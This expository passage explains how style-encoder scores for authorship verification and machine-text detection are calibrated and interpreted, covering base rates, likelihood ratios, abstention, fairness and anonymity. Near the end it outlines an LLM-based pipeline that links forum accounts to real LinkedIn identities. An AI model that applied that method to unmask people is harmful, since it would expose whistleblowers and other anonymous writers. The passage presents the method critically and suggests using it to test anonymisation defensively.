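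In Gupta and Ishihara's study of Amazon reviewers, a LUAR similarity of about 0.74 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. In that collection, even a similarity of 0.7 would suggest that two different people wrote the reviews.

Similarity scores have no fixed meaning because of how encoders learn. The contrastive loss behind LUAR depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding 0.1 to every similarity would multiply each exponential in the loss by the same factor, which would cancel and leave the loss unchanged. CISR's triplet loss also depends only on differences. An encoder can therefore rank pairs of texts very well without its similarities matching any probability. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, accept raw cosine scores from LUAR and STAR only for comparing texts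 with each other.

### Calibration

*Calibration* turns scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

For similarity scores, Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bs)))

Here s is the similarity and p(s) is the estimated probability that the two texts have the same source. To find a and b, an analyst collects pairs whose true status is known and chooses the values that make the true answers most probable. Suppose this gives a = −22 and b = 30 (invented figures):

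| Similarity s | a + bs | Probability of same source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.99 |

The curve rises with similarity, so calibration leaves the ranking of the pairs and the AUROC unchanged. It can't improve a poor encoder.

The hard part is finding suitable pairs. They should resemble the case in register, length and other conditions, but Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has defined how close the resemblance must be. Someone investigating a threatening letter will struggle to find hundreds of other threatening letters by known authors. The analyst also has to decide whether to build the different-author pairs by matching other people's writing with the disputed text or with the suspect's known writing, because the two methods can give systematically different results.

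### Choosing a threshold

A user who needs only a yes-or-no answer can skip calibration and set a threshold on the score. Rivera Soto and colleagues focus on false-positive rates up to 1%, partly because people may stop trusting a detector that raises too many false alarms.

Even a few hundred human texts give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If a teacher sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 500 human essays, the apparent rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

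The human texts also have to come from the same register as the texts the detector will check. Chatbots tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose, so human academic articles will probably lie closer to a chatbot's centroid than human Reddit posts do. A threshold that flags 1% of the Reddit posts could flag far more than 1% of the articles.

### The effect of base rates

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 92% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The value of a flag depends on how many of the essays are machine-written:

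| | 5% machine-written | 0.5% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 500 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 460 | 46 |
| Human-written essays | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged essays that are machine-written | 83% | 32% |

Both columns assume the same detector. In the second column, about two out of three flagged students wrote their own essays. If the actual false-positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the share of flagged students who did not write their own essays would fall from 32% to 19%.

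The assumed 92% is also optimistic for a single essay. It matches LUSR's average with five examples, but that test probably pooled five new texts each time.

A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes. If both detectors flag the same students because those students write formally, the second flag adds little evidence. Drafts or a document's editing history would be better evidence because they don't depend on style.

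### Likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists separate the strength of the evidence from what seemed likely beforehand. The *likelihood ratio* compares the probability of the evidence E under two hypotheses, for instance that the suspect wrote the text (H₁) and that someone else did (H₂):

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). In the university example, a flag has a probability of 0.92 if a machine wrote the essay and 0.01 if a person did, so its LR is 92. If 5% of essays are machine-written, the odds that a machine wrote a given essay are 1 to 19 before the flag and 92 to 19 after it, which gives the 83% probability in the table.

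In court, the expert provides the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury weighs it with the rest of the case. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, consider it outside an expert's role to state who wrote a disputed text. This division of work guards against the common mistake of treating the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect wrote the text. Suppose the ratio is 1,000, and 10,000 people could have written a letter, all equally likely beforehand. The odds that the suspect wrote it are then 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9%, but a juror who heard "a thousand times more probable" could easily think the case was proved.

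Platt scaling can give the likelihood ratio. If the calibration data contain equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, the prior odds are 1, so a + bs is the natural logarithm of the ratio. In the earlier table, a similarity of 0.8 gives a ratio of e², or about 7, which is fairly weak evidence. Zeng and Nini used this kind of calibration in their study of imitations and treated logarithms near zero as inconclusive.

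Some forensic statisticians object to likelihood ratios based on similarity alone. The numerator of a likelihood ratio reflects how similar the texts are, and the denominator reflects how typical their shared features are of other people. Millions of people write "lol" and skip capitals, so two chat messages that share those habits are weak evidence of a common author. Two messages that both leave out the space after every comma are stronger evidence, because fewer people do that. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how rare a shared habit is. Calibrating on chat messages accounts for what is typical of chat on average, but not for how rare a particular pair's shared habits are. Defenders of similarity-only ratios argue that they are practical. Ghatpande and colleagues used them because they had only two texts per author, too few to train an alternative that accounts for typicality.

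Researchers check likelihood ratios with a measure called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score heavily. For a same-author pair, a ratio of 100 adds 0.01 to the first average's sum, while a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7.

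Ghatpande and colleagues tested pairs of blog posts by 2,287 Japanese authors, each post about 1,000 characters long. The better of their two encoders, which they had trained to match authors, had a Cllr of 0.39. Counts of character pairs scored 0.47, and the best combination of systems scored 0.32, the same as a system that always reported a ratio of 4 in favor of the correct answer. Two posts of this length therefore provide useful evidence but usually fall well short of proof.

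A score can have the form of a likelihood ratio and still be badly wrong. LambdaG, introduced in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, sums a log likelihood ratio for each token. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, on a scale where 4 means a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1. Without calibration, LambdaG's Cllr was above 1 on every collection, which is worse than ignoring the text.

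Barlow and colleagues suspect that LambdaG overstates the evidence by treating each repetition of a habit as new evidence. They give the example of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name. He had noticed her fondness for semicolons and used even more of them than she did. If a method counted every semicolon separately, each one would strengthen the evidence that Debbie wrote the emails. Their remedy multiplies the score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text, after masking most content words. It beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests and needs no calibration data, but it relies on LambdaG's scores being roughly centred on zero. Cosine similarities are not centred on zero, so style encoders still need calibration.

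### When the true author may be absent

A detector that picks the nearest centroid always attributes the text to one of its candidates, even if the text comes from a new model that has no centroid. Unless the true source is certain to be among the candidates, the detector needs the option to abstain.

Wang describes several forms of abstention. A system may answer "none of the candidates", decline when its confidence is low, or use a separate detector to recognise input unlike anything in its training data. Abstention can greatly reduce wrong attributions. The method that identified the right blogger among 10,000 only 46% of the time named the wrong one in the other 54% of cases. With a filter that rejected unstable answers, it answered in about 42% of cases, with a precision (the share of its answers that were right) of 93.2%. It named the right author in 39.3% of all cases and the wrong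 one in about 3%.

Those figures don't apply to a search where most authors are absent from the pool. Suppose a system names the right author for 40% of texts whose author is in the pool, and wrongly names someone for 3% of texts whose author is not. The share of names that are right is 93% if half the texts have an author in the pool, but falls to 41% if only one text in 20 does.

Another safeguard is the *impostors method*, which tests whether two texts are more similar to each other than to texts by other people. With style vectors, an analyst could require a disputed text to be closer to the suspect's writing than to that of nearly all of several hundred other people. These people should write about the same subjects as the suspect. Otherwise, the suspect's writing may be closer only because it shares a topic with the disputed text.

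Some evaluations also reward abstention. One measure, c@1, gives each unanswered case partial credit equal to the share of all cases the system answered correctly. With 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, c@1 is (60 + 20 × 0.6)/100, or 0.72. Deciding the 20 unanswered cases by coin toss would give 0.70 on average.

### Pooling texts from one source

Averaging several comparisons reduces the effect of any unusual text. Suppose similarities average 0.7 for same-author pairs and 0.6 for different-author pairs, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the averages is then one standard deviation. Averaging n independent comparisons divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives

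AUROC = Φ(√n / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. The AUROC is 0.76 for one comparison, 0.94 for five and 0.99 for ten. This is close to the rise from 0.76 to 0.96 that *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* measured for LUAR when it used five blog posts instead of one on each side. Real texts aren't fully independent, since posts from the same week share a mood and a topic, so further texts usually add less than the formula predicts.

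Pooling assumes that the texts have the same source. If a chatbot wrote two of a student's five assignments, the pooled vector may match neither the student's style nor the chatbot's. The decision to pool should be based on evidence other than style, such as logins to the same account. An investigator who pools anonymous letters because they look alike, and then cites the pooled similarity as evidence, is counting the same resemblance twice.

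### Short texts and mismatched registers

An encoder produces a vector of the same size for a 20-word message as for a 2,000-word essay, and the vector doesn't indicate how much text it was computed from. In a short message, one emoji or unusual word can have a large effect on the vector.

Short texts are harder to verify or attribute, but tasks and methods differ too much for there to be a universal minimum length. Wang reports that when researchers cut texts to 250 characters, one verification method's c@1 fell from 0.97 to 0.73 and another's from 0.92 to 0.51. On a German verification benchmark, F1 rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. A study of attributing novels put the minimum for English at about 5,000 words and found that more than 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words.

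The texts in calibration pairs should be as short as those in the case, but cutting up essays isn't a good way to imitate tweets. Sentence length varies much less in tweets than in other web writing, with a standard deviation of 6.4 words compared with 21.4.

A mismatch between the known and disputed writing tends to make one author's texts look like the work of two people. In an experiment that Wang describes, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. Attribution was 94% accurate when the topic was absent from training and 82% accurate when the genre was absent. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, methods that worked well within either form did little better than guessing when applied across the two. F1 on German texts also fell as the time between them grew, from 0.90 for pairs up to a year apart to 0.69 for pairs nine to ten years apart.

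A shared register can cause the opposite error, making texts by different people look alike. Two lawyers' letters may be similar because both are legal letters, and a threshold chosen on casual emails would make that similarity look like evidence of a shared author. A low similarity between a suspect's text messages and a formal letter is therefore weak evidence that the suspect didn't write the letter, and even a high similarity between two formal letters can be weak evidence that the same person wrote both.

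### Who bears the errors

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues measured how much more often some people are wrongly matched than others. They ran 25,000 queries against 111,396 Reddit users and counted how often each user appeared in the top ten. If the rankings were random, each user would appear there about twice.

| Encoder | Users above twice the expected count | Users above five times | Worst case |
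|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (semantic) | 8,487 | 1,599 | 39 times |
| StyleDistance | 5,411 | 106 | 8.25 times |
| LUAR | 4,290 | 54 | 9.75 times |
| CISR | 2,967 | 3 | 4.5 times |

By a rough Poisson calculation, chance alone would put about 900 users in the first column, so most of the unevenness comes from the encoders. CISR spreads the risk most evenly, but it rarely finds the right author. On Reddit, LUAR is much more accurate than StyleDistance and slightly fairer, so accuracy and fairness don't always conflict. But on blogs, LUAR is less fair than either of the other style encoders.

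The people at greatest risk of false suspicion have vectors near the average of all authors, because their writing has few distinctive features and is moderately similar to almost everyone's. They aren't necessarily easier to identify when they did write the text. The Reddit users who were hardest to match to their own posts with LUAR were closer to the average than a random group of users.

Alipoormolabashi and colleagues didn't use demographic information, so their results don't show whether particular groups face more risk. Some might, because LUAR's vectors group essays by the writer's native language, so suspicion could fall on innocent people who share the true author's native language. In machine-text detection, people are at risk if their usual style resembles the support set, perhaps because they learned English from formal textbooks or write in an academic field.

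An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 5% of students belong to a group whose essays the detector wrongly flags 10% of the time, while it wrongly flags 0.5% of other students' essays. The overall rate is still about 1%, but an innocent student in the group is 20 times as likely to be accused as one outside it.

Direct evidence of such bias comes from other kinds of detector. Wegmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and others, which found that several widely used detectors often flagged essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. Rivera Soto and colleagues break down their results for frozen style encoders by source, such as Wikipedia or peer reviews, but not by the writers' native language or dialect, so their results don't show whether style detectors share this bias. A university could check by measuring false positives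 separately for each language and dialect group before using a style detector on its students.

### Anonymity

An encoder that can find a banned user's new account can also find a whistleblower's anonymous one. Anyone can run LUAR cheaply, and in a test by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues it ranked the correct Reddit user in its top eight for 82% of queries.

Language models add to the danger by using what people reveal about their lives. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to link accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts, semantic embeddings were used to find candidates, and a language model compared the best ones. The system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, while the embedding search alone found 4.4%.

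Those users had publicly linked their own accounts before the researchers removed the identifying details, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide. On the harder task of linking Reddit users across film communities, the system found only 2.8% of them at the same precision. An attacker who makes no guess for most accounts can still do harm, because if that rate held for a million accounts, it would expose 28,000 people.

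This system didn't use a style encoder, though the summaries could mention writing style. Style vectors would be most useful against people who avoid personal details, because it is harder to change your punctuation and favourite words than to leave out your employer's name. The vectors may also reveal facts about a writer without identifying them. Wegmann and colleagues warn that governments could use such profiles against dissidents, and that advertisers or insurers could use them against vulnerable customers.

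The same encoders can help protect people's anonymity by testing whether a rewritten post still reveals its author. The test mixes the author's other writing with texts by thousands of people and ranks them all by similarity to the post. If the author still ranks near the top, the rewriting has failed. A low rank is less conclusive, because another encoder might detect habits that the first one missed. Testing several encoders and pooling all the posts the person plans to publish is safer, since an attacker could do the same. The test should also include a semantic encoder, because details such as a rare hobby in a small town can identify the author even after the style has changed.
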